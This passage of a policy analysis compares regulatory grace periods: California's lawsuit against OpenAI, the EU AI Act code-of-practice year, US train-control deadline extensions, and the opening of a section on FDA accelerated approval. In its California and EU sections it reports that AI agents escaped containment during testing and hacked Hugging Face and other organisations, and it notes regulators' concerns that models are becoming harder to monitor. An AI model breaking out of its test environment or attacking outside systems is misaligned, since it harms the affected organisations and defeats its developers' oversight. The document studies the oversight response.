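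California said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage fell far short of catastrophic. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the state should have adopted his original, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's public disclosure in July went beyond what SB 53 required, which counts in its favour, although Hugging Face could have revealed the break-in itself.

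### The state's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

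According to news reports, the complaint relies on two general laws rather than on SB 53, the law California wrote for frontier developers. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

The remedies may partly explain this choice. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek only civil penalties for a breach of the framework. In this suit, Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. The fines in this suit are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Each of the two defendants would have to commit 200 violations for the total to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

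The allegations about the investigation bear most directly on good faith. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the complaint's description of the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

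OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem and had dealt constructively with the Attorney General. The company also points to a detailed technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and its notices to the affected organisations.

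If the state's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents. It would then deserve considerably less credit for disclosure, because readers of the public list could not have known how much was missing. The gap could be less damning if many of the other incidents were trivial or if OpenAI was still investigating them. OpenAI could have addressed this by publishing the total and its criteria for leaving incidents out. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI must also have given investigators the figure of 80, so it did not entirely conceal the scale of the problem from them.

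An unjustified refusal to give investigators details would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than anything in the disputes about wording. The company could not blame immature science, since it only has to hand over records it already holds. But companies facing a lawsuit, even those with sincere safety staff, often disclose as little as their lawyers think they can, and some of the redactions may be legitimate. The court can settle this by comparing what the subpoena demanded with what OpenAI supplied.

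### What verification would take

SB 53 draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". So far the state has had few ways to verify anything. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Both disputes about OpenAI's frameworks fit that prediction, since the allegations came from a small nonprofit that compared published documents and could not see what OpenAI had done internally.

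The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on the law, *Trust but Verify*, treats this as unfinished. It argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and that the government must receive enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies early choices for the state, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI, all organisations with a stake in what the state decides.

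Under the recommended changes, more detailed rules for frameworks could have required OpenAI to state the exact conditions for its misalignment safeguards before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An evaluator with access to the model could then have tested its autonomy, but only after someone developed the robust test that OpenAI lacked. A broader duty to report incidents would have given the state a report on the Hugging Face intrusion within 15 days, and perhaps on many of the other incidents that the state says it learned about only by investigating.

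## The European Union's grace year for signatories of its AI code

California had to judge OpenAI largely from what the company chose to publish. In the European Union, AI companies also report privately to a regulator, but that regulator could not punish them during the first year of their new duties, which ended on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, promised that during that year it would treat companies that signed its code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet done everything in the code.

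### The duties and the code

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website, providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical or biological attacks and loss of control over AI. By default, these additional duties cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

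The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people took part, according to the European Commission. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced models. The code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on checking whether it follows the code.

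A company that does not sign the code has to prove its compliance another way, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. Companies may opt out of a chapter, but they then lose the easier route to compliance for the duties it covers. xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, while Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed by May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

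Meta's refusal to sign the code is weak evidence of bad faith, because Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed and gave up the simplest way to show that it meets them.

### Two versions of the good-faith promise

The European Commission published two statements about signatories that fell short at first, one in its general questions and answers about the code and the other in its advice to companies on signing.

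| | General questions and answers | Advice on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Would the shortfall break the code? | The AI Office "will not" consider that it does | The AI Office "will not necessarily" consider that it does |
| Would it break the Act? | The office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" | No promise |
| Reason given | The office wants to work closely with signatories so that their models reach the market without delay | The code was new, and some measures take time |
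| How the office would regard the company | As acting in good faith | As acting in good faith |
| End date | 2 August 2026 | None stated |

Under the "will not" wording, signing the code is enough to protect a company from a finding of breach for a year. The Commission did not ask for a plan, a budget or a date, and it did not mention anything a signatory could do to lose that protection. The "will not necessarily" wording lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, find a breach if it has grounds. With this wording, the Commission also gave a reason that outsiders can assess, which is that some measures, such as the code's cybersecurity measures, take time. That reason is believable for a company still rebuilding its computer security six months later, but weak for a company that has not yet written its framework.

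Both statements rest on the same evidence of good faith, the signature. Signing demands little of a company, since a senior executive fills in a form and the company may withdraw at any time. The promise also weakened the evidence by giving stalling companies a good reason to sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of sincere companies and 75% of stalling ones would sign. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so a signature would raise an observer's estimate of the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to only about 55%. The Commission treated signatories as if their sincerity were certain.

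xAI's conduct shows what this could mean in practice. Within weeks of signing the safety chapter, xAI released the coding model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty. Breaking that limit did not necessarily breach the code, but it was better evidence about xAI's good faith than the signature was. The "will not" wording left the AI Office little room to take it into account.

The Commission gave up less than it might seem by making this promise, however, because the AI Office had no power to fine any company, including Meta, before August 2026. Signatories mainly gained a friendlier regulator and some assurance that it would not use their early shortfalls against them later.

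### A year of private talks

During the grace year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The office describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and reports that it also received information from providers (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). It also set up a taskforce of signatories to discuss how to apply the code. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, recalls the supervision as "very cooperative" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

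As the year ended, the Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were implementing it. It does not appear to have published which commitments each company had met, or how far it had got with the rest. The Commission lists signatories that agree to be named, but outsiders could not tell whether a company had made any progress since signing.

The training summaries were an exception, because the Act requires companies to publish them. Many developers had provided only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Immature science can't explain this, since a company knows what it trained its models on. Fear of copyright claims might explain it, so the missing information is better evidence of reluctance to disclose than of carelessness about safety. It also suggests that a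 year of cooperation was not enough for some companies to meet even a fairly simple duty.

Press reports also described how companies handled requests for access to their models. In May 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access and that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to a report carried by the American radio station KFGO. Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, a model that had raised concerns about cyberattacks. The company declined to discuss those risks with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

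OpenAI's offer is some evidence of good faith, since the Commission could not yet require it. But OpenAI was promoting a cybersecurity plan to European governments at the time, so it had a commercial reason to be helpful. Anthropic may have had a security reason to be slow, because wider access to a model that is good at hacking creates risks.

The EU eventually got access to Anthropic's most powerful model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported this on 10 September, more than five weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. Those powers may have helped, though Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency before they took effect.

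### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. It sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler says the office titled them "Simple request for information", but he did not find them simple. He concluded that the office expected companies to have used the year to draft their documents and either sign the code or find another way to comply.

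All the companies had to explain how they followed copyright rules. The Commission approached those that had not published a training summary or had ignored its informal questions on copyright. This was a sensible use of the grace year, because a company that has ignored an informal question has little reason to object to a formal one as premature.

Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what these covered:

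- how the company prevents people or AI systems from stealing its models
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators, and what it does with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The Commission had said companies might need more time on security. The AI Office asked about it three weeks after the grace year ended, so it could find out which signatories had used that time. The answers are not public, so only the office can compare the signatories.

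Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in very close contact with them. If so, companies that were open during the dialogues had less formal paperwork afterwards, which is a useful reward for candour. Receiving the questions would then be mild evidence that a company had shared less. But Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and a company with unusually risky models might have received questions even if it had been open.

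Christoph explains that a company can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million if it does not answer these requests, or gives incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, far more than California's maximum. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

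### Questions about escaped agents

The first serious test of these powers concerns events from the grace year. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then announced that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. The Commission thus heard directly about an intrusion that fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

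The early notice counts in the companies' favour because the Commission could not yet have fined them for staying silent. It counts only modestly because the Act already required them to report serious incidents, and a company gives up little by telling a regulator something it is about to announce.

The Commission then took a harder tone. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had withheld something or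 the office had further questions.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

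The question about every breach could be the most revealing, because California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about many more incidents than it had made public. If OpenAI gave the two regulators different totals, and different definitions or dates did not explain the gap, that would be strong evidence of bad faith. The question about changes is also useful, because a company that has changed its practices can supply dated records of what it did.

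As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no finding or fine. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The lack of a fine after four months is weak evidence of how strict the office will be. Christoph points out that the Commission opened several cases in the first year of the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, and that none of them led to a fine within that year.

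An investigation would face a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such incidents.

Since the incidents took place before 2 August 2026, a signatory might have an argument, though not a very strong one, that the Commission's good-faith promise was a promise not to reproach it for shortfalls during that period. The promise concerned companies that had not implemented everything "immediately after signing", and by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had been signatories for about a year. The argument would have been even weaker if the Commission had used the "will not necessarily" wording throughout.

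### Who does the checking

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a reply from Virkkunen to the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. The two counts may differ in date or in whom they include. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the unit have at least 160 people in 2030, about four times either figure.

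The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which contributed questions to the requests about escaped agents. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, ten months into the grace year. The regulation on how the Commission gets access to models, chooses outside experts and conducts cases that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The office needed the grace year too, because for most of it the office was still building the means to check what companies told it.

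Even with these means, the office depends heavily on the companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other campaigners argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing use and test results.

### From a commitment to a checklist

A regulator also needs to know exactly what it is checking. Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter, on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, for example, is easy to make and hard to test. Its three measures require the company to define and allocate responsibilities (Measure 8.1), give the people who hold them appropriate resources (8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (8.3).

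In October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification was greatest. The measure divides responsibility into four parts:

- risk oversight
- risk ownership
- risk support and monitoring
- risk assurance

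In a large company these would fall roughly to the board, the executives who run the work, a risk officer and the internal auditors.

The report begins with a legal analysis of the rule's ordinary meaning, its surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses both to derive priorities for carrying out each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

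This helps in practice because it breaks a vague question, such as whether a company takes responsibility for risk seriously, into narrower ones. The code already requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they allocate responsibilities, so a regulator can look there first and then ask for evidence that the arrangement exists. Judging by SaferAI's scorecard, the regulator would often find gaps in internal audit.

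A clear checklist also makes failure more informative. Before October, a company that had not appointed anyone to provide assurance could plausibly say it had read the commitment differently. That excuse will be much weaker if the company still has not appointed anyone a year later.

However, a company can easily put names beside four responsibilities. Measure 8.2 is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone because it concerns staff, money, access to information and computing power, which resemble what American prosecutors look for when they judge a compliance programme. The report gives priorities for this measure but a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1. A regulator who used only the checklist would therefore learn who is responsible for risk, but not whether those people can do anything about it.

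The report also came almost three months after the grace year ended. It would have been more useful to companies in the autumn of 2025, when they were deciding how to carry out the commitment.

### An end date without milestones

There was a good case for some leniency. The Commission published the code only 23 days before the duties began, and no company could have rebuilt its security in that time. The AI Office was new and had to learn how these companies work before it could judge them. A company is more likely to admit a weakness in private if the regulator has promised not to punish it immediately. The early warnings about the escaped agents suggest that the companies were at least willing to talk.

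The grace year's best feature was its firm end date. The Commission announced the date in advance, kept to it and sent formal requests within weeks. If it had extended the year, or let the date pass without acting, companies would have learned that its deadlines were negotiable.

But the Commission does not appear to have published any intermediate milestones. For most of the year, the public could not have distinguished a company that worked steadily from August 2025 from one that did nothing until July 2026. The AI Office may have been able to, since it could question companies in private, but it had few ways to check their answers. Christoph warned in May that gaps in compliance with the code could become accepted practice unless the office exposed them early.

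Confidentiality was partly justified, since a detailed account of a company's unfinished security would help thieves, but that does not explain why the Commission published so little about overall progress. In August 2025 it could have asked each signatory for a completion date for each unfinished measure, then reported every three months how many of those dates the companies had met, without naming companies or describing weaknesses. This would have meant little extra work for sincere companies, which would need such a schedule anyway, and it would have forced stalling companies to either promise something checkable or explain why they could not. American railway regulators attached similar conditions when they extended a deadline for train-braking systems.

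The Act now lets a company offer commitments when the Commission discusses a systemic risk with it, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding and close the matter. Christoph thinks this could work well if the AI Office uses it early and openly, but warns that companies will draw their own conclusions if the talks produce only vague assurances. A binding commitment that sets dates and names an outsider to confirm each result would be much better evidence of good faith than signing the code.

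The Commission has another chance to add milestones, because a second grace period is still running. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. Companies replace their leading models often, so the rules probably already cover the most dangerous ones, but the later date gives companies a reason to describe a heavily updated model as old. Google's dispute with the Midas Project over Deep Think shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a model is new. The Commission could ask companies now to list the models they treat as old and give a date by which each will comply or leave the market.

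## Train-braking systems in the United States: a deadline extended by milestones

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train when its crew does not. American railways had to install it by the end of 2015, and most missed the date. Congress gave them more time but attached conditions to the last two years, which the European Commission did not do when it gave AI companies a grace year. The railways finished at the end of 2020, so we can compare what observers could see along the way with the outcome.

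### A collision and a single deadline

The system connects a computer on the locomotive to equipment beside the track and servers in a central office. The computer receives signals and speed limits by radio, compares them with the train's position and speed, and warns the driver of danger. If the driver does not respond, the computer applies the brakes. The law requires a design that prevents collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

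On 12 September 2008, the driver of a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles was texting and failed to stop for a red signal. The train hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. Within weeks, Congress passed a law that gave railways until 31 December 2015 to install positive train control on main lines carrying passengers or certain toxic materials. An earlier House bill would have allowed two-year extensions, according to *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015), a report to Congress by the railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration. Congress left that power out of the final law, so the regulator could fine a late railway but could not extend its deadline.

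### Obstacles and slow effort

In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that most railways expected to miss the deadline. Two years later it interviewed 29 railways for its report *Positive Train Control* (2015). Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date.

Some of the causes were largely outside the railways' control. Only two suppliers made the central servers, two made the locomotive computers and three made the trackside equipment. One small railway could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railway intervened. Different railways' systems also had to work together, because American railways often run trains as "tenants" on track owned by another company. One large freight railway had 260 tenants and had to work out which of them needed the equipment.

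The railways were partly responsible for their problems with radio. They needed licences for radio spectrum, and some licence holders refused to sell. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission asked the railways to stop putting up radio poles because freight railways had already installed about 10,000 without the required environmental and historical reviews. The railways said this delayed them by at least a year. By 2015 only seven of the 29 railways told GAO that spectrum was still a problem.

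Comparing railways that faced similar obstacles makes slow effort easier to detect. The table shows the progress of five such railways in the summer of 2015, using data from the Federal Railroad Administration's report.

| Railway | Locomotives fully equipped | Miles of track mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Metrolink (Los Angeles commuter trains) | 109 of 109 | 361 of 361 |
| BNSF (freight) | 2,389 of 6,000 | 19,886 of 22,050 |
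| Union Pacific (freight) | 0 of 6,532 | 21,150 of 21,150 |
| Kansas City Southern (freight) | 0 of 614 | 0 of 2,227 |
| Massachusetts Bay (Boston commuter trains) | 0 of 310 | 0 of 350 |

BNSF and Union Pacific were installing the same type of system, and both had their radio spectrum. Union Pacific had mapped all its track and fitted 1,855 locomotive radios, but its count of finished locomotives was zero because none had every component. PBS NewsHour named it among the railways "lagging far behind". By February 2018 the regulator expected both companies to have certified systems running on their own locomotives, on all their required lines, by the end of that year. Judging Union Pacific only by its finished locomotives would have badly underestimated its progress.

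Kansas City Southern and Massachusetts Bay seem more like cases of slow effort, since they too had their spectrum but had not mapped any track. Massachusetts Bay, which serves Boston, may have been short of money. Five of the 13 commuter railways that GAO interviewed said their resources were limited, and some had bridges to repair. The regulator had asked Congress for funds every year since 2011, and in four of the first five years Congress gave it nothing for this purpose. The regulator did find about $650 million in other grant programmes. A shortage of money is less likely to explain the delay at Kansas City Southern, a large private freight company.

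The regulator had trouble telling these cases apart. GAO found that the railways' annual reports did not consistently describe their difficulties and that many of their installation plans were out of date. The law gave the railways little reason to correct the plans, because giving a realistic date would have meant admitting that they would violate the law. One commuter railway filed a plan with a later date, but said the plan remained suspended because the regulator could not approve it.

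### The extension step by step

In the autumn of 2015 railways warned Congress that they would probably have to shut down major routes unless it moved the deadline, as METRO Magazine reported. They disagreed about how it should do so. Of the 27 railways that told GAO they wanted an extension, 14 favoured the same one for everyone, nine favoured individual decisions, and three wanted a general extension followed by individual ones. Congress chose the combination in a law signed on 29 October 2015. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018) sets out the procedure:

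1. Within 90 days, each railway submitted a revised plan. It stated how much hardware the railway would install and how many employees it would train, in total and by the end of each year, and when it would have its spectrum.
2. The deadline moved to 31 December 2018 for every railway.
3. Each railway reported its progress every year, and the regulator had to publish the reports within 60 days. It could fine a railway for missing the yearly totals in its own plan.
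4. A railway that needed still longer could propose a later date, no more than 24 months after the new deadline, and apply for approval once it met a list of criteria.
5. The regulator had 45 days to point out any deficiencies and 90 days to decide. It had to approve every railway that met the criteria.

The criteria depended on a stage called revenue service demonstration, in which equipped trains run in regular service under specified conditions. This stage appears in the table as "in-service testing." The table follows the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*, which includes the regulator's interpretation of the law.

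| Criterion | What a railway had to show |
|---|---|
| Hardware | It had installed everything in its plan by the end of 2018 |
| Spectrum | It had acquired all the spectrum it needed by the same date |
| Training | It had trained the relevant staff on lines where the system was in field testing or in use |
| Operation, for the largest freight railways and Amtrak | It had started in-service testing or full operation on most of its required territories or route miles |
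| Operation, for other railways | It had started in-service testing on at least one territory, or met a substitute criterion set by the regulator |
| Schedule | Its plan contained a date for finishing as soon as practicable, and by the end of 2020 at the latest |
| Certification | It had promised in writing to comply fully by that date |

Five weeks later Congress weakened the arrangement with a second law. According to testimony by the regulator's chief counsel, *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (Reyes, 2018), the law barred the regulator from approving or rejecting the revised plans and from insisting that they aim for 2018. The regulator could still demand contents missing from the plans, but the railways chose their own yearly milestones, much as AI companies write their own safety frameworks.

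### Missed milestones and small fines

The first results showed that such milestones can mislead. In 2017 the regulator sent letters about 16 railways that had missed their own hardware milestones for the end of 2016, and about 17 that had installed less than half the hardware they needed. Only eight railways appear on both lists in Reyes's testimony.

BNSF and Union Pacific had missed their own milestones, though they were not among the 17 railroads with the least hardware. Massachusetts Bay and the Long Island Rail Road were among those 17 but had not missed a milestone, presumably because they had planned little for that year. A missed milestone is therefore weak evidence about effort unless the observer also knows how ambitious the milestone was. If a regulator fines companies for missing their own targets but cannot reject weak ones, companies also have a reason to aim low.

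The regulator began penalty cases against seven railways for missed hardware milestones and seven for late annual reports, its first such cases since the 2008 law. It imposed nearly $400,000 in penalties between 2017 and July 2019, according to Fleming's GAO testimony, *Positive Train Control* (2019). The industry expected to spend more than $14 billion on the system, so penalties this small can hardly have made the railways comply by themselves. A railway that failed to qualify for an extension faced a larger threat, because the regulator could fine it up to $27,904 per violation for each day it was late.

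The regulator also collected quarterly reports and warned railways that risked missing the deadline without qualifying for more time. It raised the standard as the date approached. The figures come from *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2018), earlier testimony for GAO.

| Progress as of | Share of hardware below which a railway was at risk | Railways at risk |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 50% | 17 |
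| December 2017 | 80% | 15 |
| March 2018 | 85% | 12 |
| June 2018 | 90% | 9 |

The number fell by almost half while the standard nearly doubled. This was better evidence than the railways' performance against their own milestones, because the regulator measured every railway against the same percentage.

### Who qualified, and how

At a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2018, the chairman cited a GAO finding that between seven and 19 commuter railways might not even qualify for an extension. By the end of June, only eight of the 28 commuter railways had begun in-service testing. The regulator then explained to the industry that a smaller railway might qualify by starting field testing instead, an earlier stage in which it checks that the components work together. One railway's representative had not known this. Others said they could have used the explanation a year or two earlier.

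Fleming reported that 16 railways planned to use substitute criteria and that 12 of them would rely on early field or laboratory testing. Other railways had taken about two years on average to get from the start of field testing to the start of in-service testing. A railway could therefore qualify at the end of 2018 and, at that pace, not begin in-service testing until the final deadline.

Four of the 41 railways reported that they had finished by the end of 2018. Another had a temporary exception for limited operations. By GAO's count, the regulator approved extensions for the remaining 36. It received 33 formal applications, some of which also covered tenant railways, and 18 of them arrived in December.

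Because every applicant passed, getting an extension was almost no evidence of diligence. But the criteria could still change what railways did, since a commuter railway that was at risk of failing them in March had a strong reason to install its remaining hardware by December. The date of an application may have been somewhat more informative than the approval, since BNSF applied in June and several railways waited until the last working days before Christmas.

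### Two years of uneven progress

At the end of 2018 the system was running on 71% of the required route miles. Three months later, only 38 of the 227 pairs of host and tenant railways that needed compatible systems had them (17%). Both figures were accurate, but the mileage figure mostly measured what railways had done on their own track, while compatibility depended on their neighbours.

Progress then seemed to stall. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) found that no more railways had finished in the last nine months of 2019 and that 24 of 42 had remained in the same stage. (A new commuter railway had joined the original 41.) This was partly because the categories didn't show progress within a stage. Just over half of the ten commuter railways that remained in the in-service testing stage had extended the tests to many more of their route miles. But none of the four railways still in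 field testing had extended it to more of their track.

The Federal Railroad Administration had no power to grant another extension. In February 2020 it named eight railways as at risk of missing the deadline. In May the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reported that about 1,100 route miles remained. Mass Transit's *FRA releases Q1 2020 PTC progress report* (2020) reported that the number of railways at risk had fallen to four. By August it was two, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Issues PTC Implementation Report, Finds 2 Agencies May Not Meet Deadline* (2020). On 29 December, two days before the deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The agency had certified every host railway's system, while the railways themselves reported that their systems worked together.

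GAO's warnings were reasonable even though the railways finished on time, and the milestones may not have been the reason they did. The government also provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans, roughly a quarter of the industry's expected cost. The technology improved over the same years too, as the servers that most large railways needed were still in final testing in 2015. No comparable group of railways received extra time without conditions, so it is impossible to say how much the conditions contributed.

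### What the delay cost

In May 2015 an Amtrak train going too fast derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes, said positive train control would have prevented the accident, but the system was not yet operating on that track. The original deadline was still seven months away, so the system was missing because installation took time, not because the deadline was extended.

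In December 2017, almost two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, killing three people and injuring 57. The Safety Board counted it among 22 accidents since the 2008 law that the system could have prevented. It happened during the three-year extension that Congress had given every railway without requiring it to qualify. Stricter criteria for the final two years could not have prevented the derailment, but an earlier test of progress might have.

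The regulator had seen this danger, and in 2014 and 2015 it asked Congress for the power to let railways switch on parts of the system early and to require other safety technology on lines still without the system. The October 2015 law allowed operation in phases, but the extension criteria did not require substitute protection in the meantime. A railway could meet every condition for an extension while its passengers remained exposed to the original risk. A regulator deciding whether to give a company more time should therefore ask whether the company is trying and also what will protect people until it finishes.

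### Measuring progress towards a fixed end

The hardware criterion was the best one. A railway had to declare in advance how much equipment it would install, get the regulator's approval to change that total, and spend a great deal of money to meet it. Inspectors could also count the equipment. The spectrum criterion was similarly easy to verify. A reluctant railway that met both criteria only to avoid fines would still have had to do much of the work the public needed.

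The other criteria were weaker. The regulator required training only for staff on lines where the system was already in testing or use, so a railway that had started on little track had few people to train. The written certification took almost no effort. Most importantly, a railway did not have to show that its system worked with its neighbours' systems or that the regulator had certified it as safe. Testing, certification and compatibility were among the hardest parts of the project, but the Federal Railroad Administration's guidance on the extension (2018) listed them among the tasks a railway could leave for the extra two years.

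Even so, everyone knew what counted as finished, because the law specified the accidents to prevent and the regulator could list the lines that needed protection. The project was technically difficult, and one small railway found thousands of defects in testing, but simpler forms of automatic train control had existed in Europe since the 1930s. Amtrak was already running a modern version on part of its busiest route, so a railway that claimed the work was impossible would have had to explain why others were managing it.

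However, the requirements were not entirely fixed. After the industry sued, the regulator relaxed its rules and reduced the planned coverage from about 70,000 miles to about 60,000. One commuter railway qualified for a permanent exception by dropping a single train on one day of the week. Railway Age's *House PTC hearing* reports that the Safety Board chairman reminded listeners that the system would cover only about 40% of the national network. A completion figure of 100% is reassuring only if the required work was not reduced to reach it.

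An AI company's promise to keep catastrophic risks acceptable has no fixed total comparable to the railways' 57,536 miles. Nobody can yet list all the safeguards that would be enough, and a new model may make an old list obsolete. Some parts of the promise are easier to count, such as the computers that need stronger protection against theft or the models that need an outside test before release. A regulator could ask for those totals in advance and publish yearly progress against them. But as with the railways' hardware, a company could complete every item before anyone knew whether the safeguards worked together.

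## Drugs approved before the proof: overdue confirmatory trials

The railways got extra time to install a system that everyone expected to prevent collisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a bigger risk with some drugs by letting companies sell them before anyone knows whether they help patients, as long as the companies promise to find out.

The FDA introduced this arrangement, called accelerated approval, in 1992, in response to the HIV crisis. A company must normally show that a drug improves how patients feel, how they function or how long they live. Under accelerated approval, it can rely on an indirect measure, called a surrogate endpoint, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For cancer drugs, this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test for the benefit itself. If the trial succeeds,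 the FDA converts the approval to a full one. According to the FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), the agency can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it with due diligence.

Early access is valuable when the drug works. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. Patients would have lost much of that time if the regulator had always waited for proof.

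### How often the trials were late

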